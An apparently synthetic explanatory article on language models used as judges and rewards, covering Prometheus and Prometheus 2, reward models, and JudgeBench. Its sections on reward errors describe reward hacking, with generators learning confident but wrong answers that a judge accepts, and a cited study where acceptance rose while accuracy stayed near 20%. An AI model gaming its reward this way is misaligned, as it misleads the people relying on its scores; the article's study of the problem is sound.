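# Language models trained as judges: how well Prometheus and similar reward models track correct reasoning

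## What a judge model is and how it becomes a reward

A judge model is a language model that grades or compares the answers of other language models and gives its verdict in text. Prompted judges are general-purpose chatbots instructed to grade, while fine-tuned judges have had further training on examples of grading. Prometheus is a family of fine-tuned judges that anyone can download. *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) presents the family's second version as an open alternative to commercial judges such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which cost money to use and whose training data are secret.

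Developers use a judge's grades to compare finished models. They also use them as a reward, which is a score that answer selection or model training is designed to increase. The judge has to be better for this second use, especially in mathematics, code and science, where an answer can read well and still be wrong.

### Why models grade other models

A short program can mark a multiple-choice test, but not an explanation of inflation or a travel essay, which can be good in many different ways. Older automatic metrics, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, so they give low marks to good answers that use different words. Human experts judge much better, but they are slow and expensive.

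In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) noted that people strongly preferred chat-trained models to the base models they were built from, yet standard multiple-choice benchmarks barely showed the difference. They proposed using a strong model to judge answers in place of people. GPT-4's verdicts on open-ended questions matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another.

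### Direct assessment and pairwise ranking

In direct assessment, the judge reads one answer and scores it on a fixed scale. Kim and colleagues give the judge four inputs: the instruction, the answer, a reference answer that counts as excellent, and a score rubric. The rubric states a criterion ("is the solution correct, and does each step follow?") and describes what earns each score from 1 to 5. The judge writes feedback first, then gives a whole-number score. Because a language model generates each piece of text from what came before, the score can draw on the feedback. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes other scales, ranging from 1–3 to 0–100, as well as yes-or-no questions.

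In pairwise ranking, the judge reads two answers to the same instruction and picks the better one. Prometheus 2 again takes a criterion, but without the description of each score, and can also take a reference answer. It writes a comparison and then names the winner. Some other judges can also declare a tie.

Direct assessment takes fewer calls to the judge model than pairwise comparison. Scoring ten answers takes ten calls, while comparing every pair takes 45, and for a hundred answers the number of pairs rises to 4,950. Many judges also tend to favour whichever answer comes first. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers and then swapped their order, its verdict stayed the same in only 65% of cases. A careful user therefore runs each comparison in both orders, which takes 90 calls for ten answers. Direct assessment avoids this problem, but a five-point scale gives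 many answers the same score. Zheng and colleagues warn that direct assessment may miss small differences between answers and that absolute scores are likely to shift when the judge model changes.

### Scalar reward models

A scalar reward model does a similar job without writing anything. It reads a question and an answer and outputs one number. Developers usually build one by replacing the final layer of a language model, which chooses the next word, with a layer that has a single output.

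The training data are human choices. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes, hired labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Training then adjusts the reward model so that the preferred answer in each pair tends to get the higher number. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

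P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, and sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is a function that turns any number into a probability. Suppose answer A has a reward of 2.0 and answer B a reward of 0.5. The sigmoid of the difference, 1.5, is about 0.82, so the model predicts that people would choose A roughly 82 times in 100. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's actual choice. It is 0.20 if the labeller chose A and 1.70 if the labeller chose B. In the second case, training narrows the gap between the two rewards or reverses it.

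The predicted preference between two responses depends only on the difference between their rewards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that rewards of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 82% probability as any other pair 1.5 apart, so a single reward can't be interpreted on its own. A score of 4 from a rubric-based judge can be, because the rubric describes what a 4 is.

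A user can give a judge a new rubric with every question, whereas a scalar reward model has the labellers' preferences fixed in its parameters. It learns those preferences from labels that record which answer won but not why. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), the model makes up for the missing reasons by relying on patterns across similar pairs. If the winning answers tend to be long and neatly laid out, the model can start to reward length and layout themselves. A judge's written feedback gives a person something to check, although it may be false.

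The designs overlap. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, note that a judge can be seen as a generative reward model, meaning one that produces text, because its preferences can also be used in training. A judge can also supply a finely graded number. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, asked judges whether a solution's final answer was correct and converted how strongly the model favoured "Yes" over "No" into a reward between 0 and 1.

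### Three ways to turn a grade into a reward

Reranking, or best-of-N, is the simplest way to use a judge as a reward. The generator, the model being judged, writes N answers to the same question, and the system keeps the one the judge rates highest. The generator doesn't change. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, tested this with ten answers per question, which the judge either compared in a round-robin of pairs or scored individually from 1 to 5. A larger N makes it more likely that at least one answer is correct. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, observe that it also makes it more likely that at least one exploits the reward model.

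A judge can also evaluate answers before they are complete. In the beam search that Zhou, Xu and colleagues set up, the generator writes ten versions of the first line of a solution, and the system keeps the five that the judge ranks highest. The generator then writes two continuations of each, and the cycle repeats with these ten partial solutions until the surviving ones are finished. This task is awkward for most judges because they were trained on complete answers, and a partial proof may contain no errors but still follow an approach that won't work.

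Process reward models suit this task better because they score each step of a solution. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to mark individual steps of model-written mathematics solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and collected 800,000 labels. Their model learned to predict the probability that each step is correct, and it scores a whole solution by multiplying these probabilities. A three-step solution with probabilities of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.10 therefore scores about 0.095, and the 0.10 shows that the third step is probably wrong.

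They compared the process reward model with an outcome reward model, which learns only whether a finished solution is right, usually from an automatic check of the final answer. That check gives full credit to a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning. Step labels catch the bad reasoning but require far more human effort. A process reward model is still a learned model, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that it can be biased or exploited like any other.

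In reinforcement learning, the generator writes answers, the judge scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the generator's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. This loop repeats, often for hundreds of steps or more. OpenAI trained InstructGPT this way, using a scalar reward model and subtracting a penalty from the reward when the generator drifted too far from its starting point.

When a rubric has several criteria, the reward can be a weighted sum of the scores, as described in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026). With weights of 3 for correctness, 1 for clarity and 1 for layout, a clear, tidy but wrong solution should earn 2 points out of 5. If the judge overlooks the error, the solution earns all 5, and training makes the model more likely to produce similar solutions.

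### Preference and correctness

How good a judge is depends on what its verdicts are compared with. One standard is human preference, meaning which answer people choose. Frick and colleagues took 16,038 such choices, made by 6,120 people, from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. Preference has no correct answer beyond the votes themselves, and people differ. The labellers who trained InstructGPT's reward model agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so even an excellent predictor of preference will often disagree with any single voter.

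The other target is objective correctness, which is decided by a known solution or a set of program tests rather than by vote. For this part of their benchmark, Frick and colleagues drew 32 answers to each question from a single model, checked each one automatically, and paired right answers with wrong ones. Because both answers in a pair come from the same model, they tend to look alike, so style helps a judge less.

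A school arithmetic problem shows how the targets can diverge. Randy has drawn 5 pictures, Peter 3 more than Randy, and Quincy 20 more than Peter. The question asks for the total. In Wang's experiments, a small model replied in full sentences. It correctly worked out 8 pictures for Peter and 28 for Quincy, and explained that the last step was to add the three numbers, but it gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41. A second, hypothetical reply consists only of "5 + 8 + 28 = 41".

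The terse reply ranks first on correctness, and the fluent one gets no credit for its two good steps because only the final number is checked. A human voter who redoes the addition will choose the terse reply, but one who skims may well choose the reply that explains itself. For a judge that learned from many votes of the second kind, choosing the fluent reply would be correct by the standard of its training. The judge in Wang's experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters, accepted the answer of 31 with a score of 0.82.

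Tan and colleagues propose an order of priority for such conflicts. An answer should first follow the instruction, then be correct, and style should decide only between answers that do both. They doubt that crowds keep to this order on hard problems, where checking a proof or a program takes expertise and time, and where the longer or more plausible answer may win the vote. Human votes and correctness will mostly agree on easy questions, so a judge's high agreement with human votes is weak evidence of how well it judges difficult mathematics.

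### Why errors cost more in a reward

A leaderboard can still be accurate when the judge makes a fair number of mistakes. If the judge overrates a certain kind of wrong answer, and all the models on the list produce that kind about equally often, their order hardly changes. But when the judge's scores are used as a reward, the procedure that uses them favours whatever scores well, including those wrong answers.

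Suppose a generator answers 20 questions in 100 correctly, and the judge accepts every correct answer along with one wrong answer in ten. It accepts 28 answers, 8 of them wrong, so 92% of its verdicts are right. Now suppose those 8 wrong answers have something in common, such as confident, orderly working with a slip in the final sum. Training rewards them as much as the correct ones, and they may be much easier to learn to produce. If the generator comes to write all its wrong answers this way, the judge accepts all 100 answers, though only 20 are correct. Its accuracy falls to 20% even though the judge hasn't changed, because the 92% was measured on a mix of answers that the generator no longer produces.

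In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a small model on its own verdicts, with its written reasoning suppressed. Acceptance rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%.

The general pattern, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is called Goodhart's law. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied it by using a large reward model in place of human judges and training smaller reward models to imitate it. As they optimised a generator harder for a smaller model's score, the score from the large model first rose and then fell. They call this overoptimisation, and it happened with both best-of-N and reinforcement learning.

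Only some errors do this kind of damage. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Noise wastes effort because some answers win by luck. Gao and colleagues show that if well-behaved independent noise were the only fault, true quality would still rise with the score, but more slowly. Bias is worse because it is tied to features that a generator can learn to reproduce. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) disputes the common assumption that every departure from the true reward is harmful. For instance, an error about answers that the generator never writes does no harm. Two judges with the same overall accuracy can therefore differ greatly as rewards, depending on whether their mistakes fall on answers that the generator can easily learn to write.

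## How Prometheus was built and how well it matches ratings of chat answers

*PROMETHEUS* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, October 2023) introduced the first Prometheus model. The team, mostly from the South Korean university KAIST and the internet company Naver, wanted a judge that researchers could run on their own machines. GPT-4 was the usual judge at the time, and they estimated that using it to grade four models, each in four sizes, on 1,000 questions could cost more than $2,000. OpenAI could also change GPT-4 without notice, which made old scores hard to reproduce. Open models graded poorly against custom rubrics, even at 70 billion parameters. So the team had GPT-4 write a large set of graded answers and trained a smaller open model on them.

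### The Feedback Collection

The training set, the Feedback Collection, began with 50 rubrics that the researchers wrote. They used GPT-4 to expand these to 1,000, repeatedly giving it four of the originals at random and having it write a new one in the same format. GPT-4 also paraphrased the new rubrics so that the judge would learn to handle different wordings of the same criterion.

GPT-4 then wrote 20 instructions to suit each rubric, 20,000 in all, and a reference answer for each instruction. The rubrics came first because many of them fit only certain questions. For example, a rubric for judging whether a reply is formal enough to send to a boss can't be used to grade a maths problem.

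Finally, GPT-4 wrote five more answers to each instruction, one for each score from 1 to 5. The prompt contained the target score, the rubric and the reference answer, with instructions to write an answer that would earn that score and feedback explaining why. This produced 100,000 graded answers, 20,000 at each score, so that the training data wouldn't bias the judge toward a particular score. The instructions also required each answer to have as many sentences as the reference answer, so that the judge wouldn't learn to equate length with quality. Most answers were around 200 tokens (words or parts of words) long.

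The instance outlined here comes from a test set, Feedback Bench, that Kim and colleagues built in the same way.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Explain photosynthesis so that a middle school student could understand it |
| Answer to grade | A short account with chemical formulas and terms such as "chlorophyll" and "biochemical reaction" |
| Reference answer | A longer account that compares plants to little chefs and sunlight, water and carbon dioxide to their ingredients |
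| Rubric | Can a non-expert understand the answer? 1: full of jargon. 3: somewhat clear, but still challenging. 5: completely clear |
| Feedback | The explanation is decent, but the technical terms and formulas could confuse a student, and a simpler analogy would help |
| Score | 3 |

The judge learns to produce the last two parts from the first four. The graded answer gets the science broadly right, and the two points it loses are for vocabulary.

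### What the procedure leaves out

The prompt used to generate instructions called for maths or coding problems only when a rubric concerned logical ability, so few problems had a checkable solution. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers even for those, without any step to run programs or compare results with known solutions. A wrong reference answer could therefore enter the training data as an example of an excellent answer.

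The errors are also unusual because they come from answers that GPT-4 wrote to be weak. When the prompt called for an answer worth 2 out of 5, GPT-4 wrote one, and its feedback justified the score the prompt had already set. Neither GPT-4 nor a person had to find an error that nobody had planned. When a model tries to solve a problem and fails, the mistake is often in work that otherwise looks sound, like the wrong total in Wang's arithmetic example. A judge can learn from Prometheus's data what deliberately weak answers look like, but this may be little help with a wrong answer that came from a serious attempt.

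### Training the judge

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2-Chat, an open chat model from Meta. Each training text contains the prompt, the feedback, the marker "[RESULT]" and the score, in that order. The marker keeps the output from breaking down between the feedback and the score and lets a program find the score easily. Without this training, Llama-2-Chat often gave its verdict in a form a program couldn't read.

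The loss, which is the penalty that training reduces, covers only what the judge has to write:

loss = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the whole prompt, including the answer to grade, and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the feedback, the marker and the score. The loss doesn't include predictions of the question or the graded answer. Kim and colleagues found that a judge graded poorly when it was also trained to predict those. The score is a single token after a paragraph of feedback, so most of the loss comes from the wording of the feedback.

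### Agreement with human raters

The usual measure of agreement on scores is the Pearson correlation. For human scores x and judge scores y, with averages x̄ and ȳ, it is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²)

A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of scores, plotted against each other, lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation. If people score four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the judge scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is still 1, even though the judge scores each answer one point lower than people do.

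The best-known result for Prometheus is a correlation of 0.897 between the 13-billion-parameter version's scores and those of human raters. In the same study, GPT-4 reached 0.882 and GPT-3.5-Turbo 0.392. Nine crowdworkers each graded 45 answers, and every answer had its own rubric. The questions came from Feedback Bench and from two sets of 80 chat questions, Vicuna Bench and MT-Bench. With 45 items, the standard 95% confidence interval around 0.897 runs from about 0.82 to 0.94, which is too wide to show whether Prometheus or GPT-4 agrees better with human raters.

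Kim and colleagues excluded all maths and coding questions from this study. They give this as one reason for the strong result, since GPT-4 was still hard to beat on such questions. The 0.897 figure therefore does not measure how well Prometheus grades maths or code.

The crowdworkers also compared the judges' written feedback, preferring Prometheus's to GPT-4's 58.62% of the time and to GPT-3.5-Turbo's 79.57% of the time. They rejected GPT-4's feedback mainly for being general or abstract, and Prometheus's mainly for being too critical.

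People can prefer false feedback, as one published example shows. In the question, Suresh faces a pole just after sunrise, and its shadow falls exactly to his right. The sun is in the east, so the shadow points west and Suresh is facing south. The answer under review had him facing west and then east. GPT-4 gave the answer a 3, and its feedback included the correct direction. Prometheus gave the answer a 1, arguably a better score for a wrong and self-contradictory reply, but its feedback had Suresh facing west. The annotators marked GPT-4's feedback down as abstract.

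### Agreement with GPT-4

A larger test compared the judges' scores with GPT-4's on 2,360 answers and 1,222 rubrics. It added FLASK, a set of 200 questions with 12 broad rubrics such as logical correctness and readability. The table gives Pearson correlations. The second row shows results for a comparison model that Kim and colleagues trained on other FLASK questions, using only the 12 broad rubrics.

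| Judge | Feedback Bench, new rubrics | Vicuna Bench | MT-Bench | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 13B, prompted | 0.450 | 0.211 | −0.020 | 0.265 |
| Llama-2-Chat 13B, trained on 12 rubrics | 0.454 | 0.307 | 0.417 | 0.517 |
| Prometheus 13B | 0.860 | 0.466 | 0.473 | 0.467 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.563 | 0.270 | 0.275 | 0.422 |
| GPT-4, grading again | 0.743 | 0.925 | 0.952 | 0.835 |

Prometheus did far better than the model it started from on every benchmark, but its agreement with GPT-4 fell by almost half outside its own test distribution. In a linear fit, its scores explain 74% of the variation in the target scores on Feedback Bench but only 22% on Vicuna Bench.

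On Vicuna Bench, MT-Bench and FLASK, the target is the grade GPT-4 gave after reading the answer, while on Feedback Bench it is the score GPT-4 was prompted to write the answer to match. GPT-4's later grades correlated only 0.743 with those requested scores, so Prometheus was better than GPT-4 at recovering them. Kim and colleagues call this natural, and it is unsurprising given that Prometheus was trained on 100,000 examples of GPT-4 writing to a set score.

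The Prometheus paper suggests that the drop on the chat benchmarks comes from the questions. Those in the Feedback Collection are long and detailed, while the chat benchmarks contain short ones, such as a request to explain quantum mechanics. The answers probably matter as well. Feedback Bench has answers written for every score from 1 to 5, whereas the answers in the other benchmarks come from four chat models and were all meant to be good, which makes them harder to tell apart.

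The model trained on 12 rubrics beat Prometheus on FLASK, where its training and test questions came from the same source, and lost to it everywhere else. This supports the idea that the training domain matters. Kim and colleagues conclude that the best way to build a judge for a specific task may be to train it directly on data of that kind.

They also retrained the 7-billion-parameter version with parts of the training data removed. The full version correlated 0.847 with the set scores on new rubrics. Training without the rubric lowered this to 0.745, training on the score alone without feedback lowered it to 0.673, and removing the reference answer lowered it the most.

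### Choosing between two answers

Kim and colleagues also tested whether Prometheus could work as a reward model, which has to tell better answers from worse ones. They used two sets of answer pairs that people had already judged. HHH Alignment, from the AI company Anthropic, has 221 pairs that concern helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty and other qualities. The second set has human votes on pairs of MT-Bench answers. Prometheus received no reference answer for either set, because it was being tested as a reward model.

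This first Prometheus had learned only direct assessment, so it scored the two answers separately, and the higher score won. Ties are common on a five-point scale, but HHH Alignment doesn't allow them. So Kim and colleagues set the judge's temperature to 1.0, where repeated runs can give different scores, and repeated the grading until one answer scored higher.

Chance plays a large part in this method. Suppose the judge gives answer A a 5 in 10% of runs and answer B a 5 in 5% of runs, and otherwise gives each a 4. The scores differ in 14% of rounds, so a verdict takes about seven rounds on average, and A wins 68% of the time and B 32%. On the MT-Bench pairs, where voters could declare a tie, equal scores counted as a tie, so no repetition was needed.

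Prometheus 13B matched human judgments on 79.19% of the HHH Alignment pairs and 57.72% of the MT-Bench pairs, compared with 88.69% and 63.87% for GPT-4. Random choice would match on 50% of the HHH Alignment pairs and about 34% of the MT-Bench pairs, which had three possible verdicts.

These percentages come from few cases. Of the 221 pairs in HHH Alignment, GPT-4 got 196 right, the smaller Prometheus 177, Prometheus 13B 175 and GPT-3.5-Turbo 174. ALMOST, the better of two existing reward models in the comparison, got 168, and Llama-2-Chat 13B got 163 without any training as a judge. The margin of error is about five percentage points either way, so GPT-4 is clearly ahead but the order of the others is uncertain. Kim and colleagues also warn that the comparison isn't entirely fair to models that rank answers directly, since Prometheus could try again after a tie.

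### Prometheus 2 and the Preference Collection

In May 2024 Kim and colleagues released Prometheus 2, which can also compare two answers directly. To train it to do this, they built a second training set, the Preference Collection, from the first. Each of the 20,000 instructions has five answers, which make ten pairs, for a total of 200,000 pairs. In each pair, the answer with the higher assigned score counts as the winner.

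GPT-4 then wrote new feedback on each pair. Its prompt included the winner and the reference answer. GPT-4 was asked to write a comparison that ended by choosing that winner, and to write as if it already knew what was in the reference answer, without mentioning it. A judge trained on this feedback may learn to write confidently even when it has no reference answer.

Five annotators checked 200 of these comparisons and found that 99.5% of the feedback matched its verdict and 98.5% fitted the criterion. Neither figure measures whether the verdict was right. The Preference Collection reuses the instructions and answers of the Feedback Collection, so it adds comparisons but no new problems or kinds of error.

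### Merging two judges into one

Kim and colleagues trained two copies of the same base model separately, one on each collection, and then combined their parameters. In its simplest form, linear merging, this is a weighted average:

θ_final = α·θ_d + (1 − α)·θ_p

Here θ_d are the parameters of the copy trained on direct assessment, θ_p are those of the copy trained on pairwise ranking, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. If a parameter is 0.20 in one copy and 0.60 in the other, an α of 0.5 makes it 0.40 in the merged judge. The merged judge is a single model of the original size that handles both formats.

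The released models use a variant, DARE-Linear, which works on the changes that training made to the base model's parameters θ_init. In outline:

θ_final = θ_init + α·D(θ_d − θ_init) + (1 − α)·D(θ_p − θ_init)

The operation D sets a random share of the changes to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate. If it discards half of them, for example, it doubles the others. This is meant to remove redundant changes and so reduce conflicts between the two copies. Without D, the formula would be the plain average. For the 7-billion-parameter model, DARE-Linear did only slightly better than linear merging, averaging 0.660 against 0.652 on four direct-assessment benchmarks and 78.4% against 78.1% on four pairwise ones. Two other variants, TIES and Task Arithmetic, did clearly worse at direct assessment, averaging 0.614 and 0.582, and judges merged by Task Arithmetic often failed to give a valid verdict.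 One table of settings in the paper lists linear merging for the 7-billion-parameter model, but the model's published scores match those for DARE-Linear.

The more important comparison is with joint training, in which a single model learns both formats from the combined data. The base models were Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, a larger model with eight expert networks. The direct assessment score is the average correlation with GPT-4 on Vicuna Bench, MT-Bench and FLASK. The pairwise ranking score is the average agreement with people on HHH Alignment, MT-Bench pairs and Auto-J Eval.

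| Training | Mistral-7B, direct | Mistral-7B, pairwise | Mixtral-8x7B, direct | Mixtral-8x7B, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 0.417 | 64.1% | 0.541 | 74.6% |
| Only the format tested | 0.539 | 72.6% | 0.625 | 75.4% |
| Joint training | 0.485 | 73.1% | 0.595 | 75.3% |
| Merging | 0.61 or 0.62 | 73.5% | 0.670 | 79.2% |

The merged Mistral-7B judge has two averages for direct assessment because the paper gives two different FLASK scores for it, 0.617 and 0.659. Either way, joint training made direct assessment worse than training on that format alone, and merging made it better. In pairwise ranking, the advantage of merging over joint training is large for Mixtral-8x7B but negligible for Mistral-7B. On HHH Alignment, the jointly trained Mistral-7B judge scored 80.1%, against 74.7% for the merged one.

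Kim and colleagues also merged pairs of judges trained on the same format with different random seeds, to test whether averaging any two models might help by smoothing out their individual quirks. These merged judges did slightly worse than single judges, which suggests that the benefit comes from combining the formats. The researchers don't have a full explanation, but their best guess is that direct assessment and pairwise ranking are similar enough for merging to work, yet different enough to interfere with each other in joint training.

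### How much Prometheus 2 gained

Prometheus 2 agreed with GPT-4 and with people more closely than the first version did. On Vicuna Bench, the larger Prometheus 2 model had a correlation of 0.685 with a November 2023 version of GPT-4, compared with 0.492 for the first Prometheus 13B. On MT-Bench, the correlation was 0.665, compared with 0.404. On FLASK, which also has human scores, the correlation with those scores rose from 0.449 to 0.555. GPT-4 reached 0.679, so Prometheus 2 closed a little under half of the gap between the first version and GPT-4.

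The next table sets Prometheus 2 beside its base models and GPT-4. The pairwise columns leave out pairs that people called a tie.

| Judge | FLASK, correlation with people | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench pairs | Auto-J Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, prompted | 0.377 | 67.4% | 63.8% | 60.9% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.545 | 74.7% | 70.8% | 75.1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, prompted | 0.420 | 77.4% | 71.4% | 73.5% |
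| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 0.555 | 85.5% | 72.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 | 0.679 | 91.0% | 79.9% | 83.1% |

The larger model had much of its performance before it was trained as a judge. On the MT-Bench pairs, 300,000 training examples raised Mixtral-8x7B's accuracy by about half a percentage point, and prompting it without that training worked better than using the trained 7-billion-parameter judge. Training helped much more on HHH Alignment and Auto-J Eval. When ties count, Prometheus 2 8x7B agreed with people on only 55.1% of MT-Bench pairs, compared with 57.7% for the first Prometheus, although the two papers handled ties differently.

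Kim and colleagues had the judges score the answers in each pair separately and checked whether the answer people preferred got the higher score. The larger model was less accurate this way than when it compared the two answers directly. Its accuracy fell from 72.0% to 61.7% on MT-Bench pairs and from 80.0% to 66.5% on Auto-J Eval, where GPT-4's fell from 83.1% to 54.3%. The judges' 1-to-5 scores are therefore a weaker reward signal for training than the pairwise figures suggest.

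The scores also vary from run to run. Kim and colleagues had the models grade the same answers three times and calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of consistency where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The larger model's alpha was 0.64 on Vicuna Bench, 0.69 on MT-Bench and 0.79 on FLASK, while GPT-4's was between 0.74 and 0.84.

### Later models in the line

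The same group gave reasoning more attention in its next benchmark, *The BIGGEN BENCH* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024), which used the Prometheus prompt to grade 103 models on nine abilities, including reasoning and planning. Each of the 765 questions has its own rubric. For a maths problem, the criterion might be whether the solution substitutes variables logically, whereas a general rubric would cover only whether the answer is helpful. Notes by hyoo14 (2025), also titled *The BIGGEN BENCH*, describe Prometheus-2-BGB-8x7B, a version of the larger Prometheus 2 trained further on answers to this benchmark.

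Other models adapt Prometheus's method to new kinds of input. Prometheus-Vision (2024) grades answers about images. Hercule (2024) was trained on translations of the Feedback Collection into six languages and offers only direct assessment.

M-Prometheus, from April 2025, covers both formats and comes in sizes of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025) kept the original 1,000 rubrics but had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write new instructions, answers and feedback for five languages besides English. They added 80,000 graded translations, and left out the reference answer in half of the new material so the judge would learn to work without one. A model still wrote the answers to match scores chosen in advance.

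Pombal and colleagues also trained four base models on the original Prometheus 2 data, which separates the effect of the training data from that of the base model. They used joint training for simplicity. On RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two answers in chat, safety and reasoning, the judge built on Mistral-7B scored 70.8% and the one built on Qwen2.5-7B, a newer model from Alibaba, scored 77.7%. Qwen2.5-7B without any judge training scored 78.2%. The finished M-Prometheus 7B was also less accurate than its base model on English reasoning questions, scoring 61% against 68%. By 2025, this style of training no longer consistently improved a good base model's English verdicts, although it greatly improved the grading of literary translation.

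### Prometheus as a "universal reward model"

Kim and colleagues write in the abstract of the first paper that the preference results highlight Prometheus's "potential as an universal reward model". "Universal" here means that a user could supply any criterion and get a usable reward. As of August 2026, the Hugging Face page for *prometheus-7b-v2.0* still described Prometheus 2 as a reward model for reinforcement learning from human feedback and listed 13,776 downloads in the previous month.

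Prometheus was trained only to score single answers, yet it also got better at picking the answer people preferred, even without a reference answer. Pombal and colleagues had a small model write 30 answers to each of 500 chat questions in French, Chinese and Hindi, and kept the one that a judge scored highest. The chosen answers had an expected win rate against the small model's ordinary output of 62.6% with Prometheus 2 7B as the judge, 66.4% with M-Prometheus 7B, and 55.9% with Qwen2.5-7B, which had not been trained as a judge. However, another language model decided which answers won, so these figures don't directly measure what people would prefer.

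The two original papers compare verdicts on existing answers. Neither uses Prometheus to select a generator's answers or to train a generator, which Kim and colleagues leave to future work. The preference tests also provide little evidence about custom criteria, because HHH Alignment uses four broad ones and the MT-Bench pairs use only general human preference. The thousand detailed rubrics that distinguish Prometheus appear in the tests of direct assessment, where the judge had a reference answer.

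The larger gap is that these tests don't directly measure whether Prometheus recognises correct answers. Some MT-Bench questions involve maths or code, but that test treats the verdict people voted for as the right one, and the human scoring study left such questions out. In one published example, the task was to write a C++ program that counts how often a chosen word appears in a text file. The program under review reads each word into the same variable that holds the chosen word and then compares the variable with itself, so it counts every word. GPT-4 identified the fault and gave the program 3 out of 5, but Prometheus 13B gave it 5 and described it as correct, efficient and well documented.

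## Testing judges on maths, code and science answers with known solutions

Measuring how often a judge accepts wrong answers takes many answers that have already been checked against a known solution or a set of program tests. JudgeBench, which Tan and colleagues released in 2024, gives the judge pairs of such answers, one right and one wrong, and tests whether it picks the right one. Several later tests use a similar method.

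### How JudgeBench makes a pair

Tan and colleagues took questions from datasets with answer keys. From MMLU-Pro, they used college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, from physics to law, with up to ten options each. They took logic puzzles and competition maths from LiveBench, and programming problems with tests from LiveCodeBench.

OpenAI's GPT-4o then answered each question several times, and a program checked every answer. The researchers dropped any question whose answers were all right or all wrong, so they could take one right and one wrong answer from each remaining question. Of 1,400 MMLU-Pro questions, 347 passed this filter, and they kept 154 of them, 11 per subject.

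Automatic checks sometimes reject a right answer because of its formatting, so a judge could score well just by spotting odd formatting. To prevent this, the researchers also had GPT-4o-mini check the answers and removed any on which it disagreed with the automatic check. The finished test has 350 pairs: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on maths and 42 on coding.

The filter keeps questions that GPT-4o solves only some of the time. The wrong answers are therefore failed attempts by a strong model, unlike the deliberately weak answers in Prometheus's training data. An answer counts as right if its final result is correct or its program behaves correctly, so it may still contain a bad step.

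JudgeBench takes both answers in a pair from the same model, which removes most stylistic clues. A judge can't do well just by recognising a stronger model's layout and tone, or by favouring its own writing. The right answers average 562 tokens and the wrong ones 561, so a judge that prefers longer answers gains almost nothing.

The drawback is that the test is especially hard for the model that wrote the answers. Tan and colleagues made a second set of 270 pairs from answers by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude judged 64.3% of GPT-4o's pairs correctly but only 44.8% of its own. GPT-4o's accuracy varied much less, from 56.6% on its own pairs to 53.9% on Claude's.

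### What a guessing judge would score

The judge compares each pair of answers twice, with their order swapped the second time. It gets credit if it picks the right answer both times, or picks it once and declares a tie the other time. If it picks a different answer when the order changes, it gets no credit for that pair.

Suppose a judge can't tell the two answers apart, never declares a tie, and picks whichever comes first with probability q. To get a pair right, it has to pick the first answer in one order and the second answer in the other:

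P(right in both orders) = q(1 − q)

A judge that flips a coin each time scores 25%. One that picks the first answer 90% of the time, regardless of content, scores 9%, and one that always picks it scores 0%. When Tan and colleagues simply prompted Mistral-7B, the base model for the smaller Prometheus 2, for a verdict, it chose the first answer in 624 of 700 judgments. A judge that picked the first answer that often regardless of content would score about 10%. Mistral-7B scored 7.43%, so it may not have been distinguishing between the answers at all.

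A scalar reward model scores each answer separately, so the order of the answers can't affect the result. Even if its scores are unrelated to correctness, it gets half the pairs right. A score of 40% is therefore well above chance for a judge that compares answers in text, but below chance for a scalar reward model. Tan and colleagues use 50% as the random baseline for both, which is harsh on a judge whose verdict can change with the order, and they describe most fine-tuned judges as far below it.

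Many other studies average a judge's accuracy over the two orders, which makes 50% the score for guessing. If a changed verdict means that the judge was right once and wrong once, the two measures are related in this way:

average accuracy = share right in both orders + ½ × share with changed verdicts

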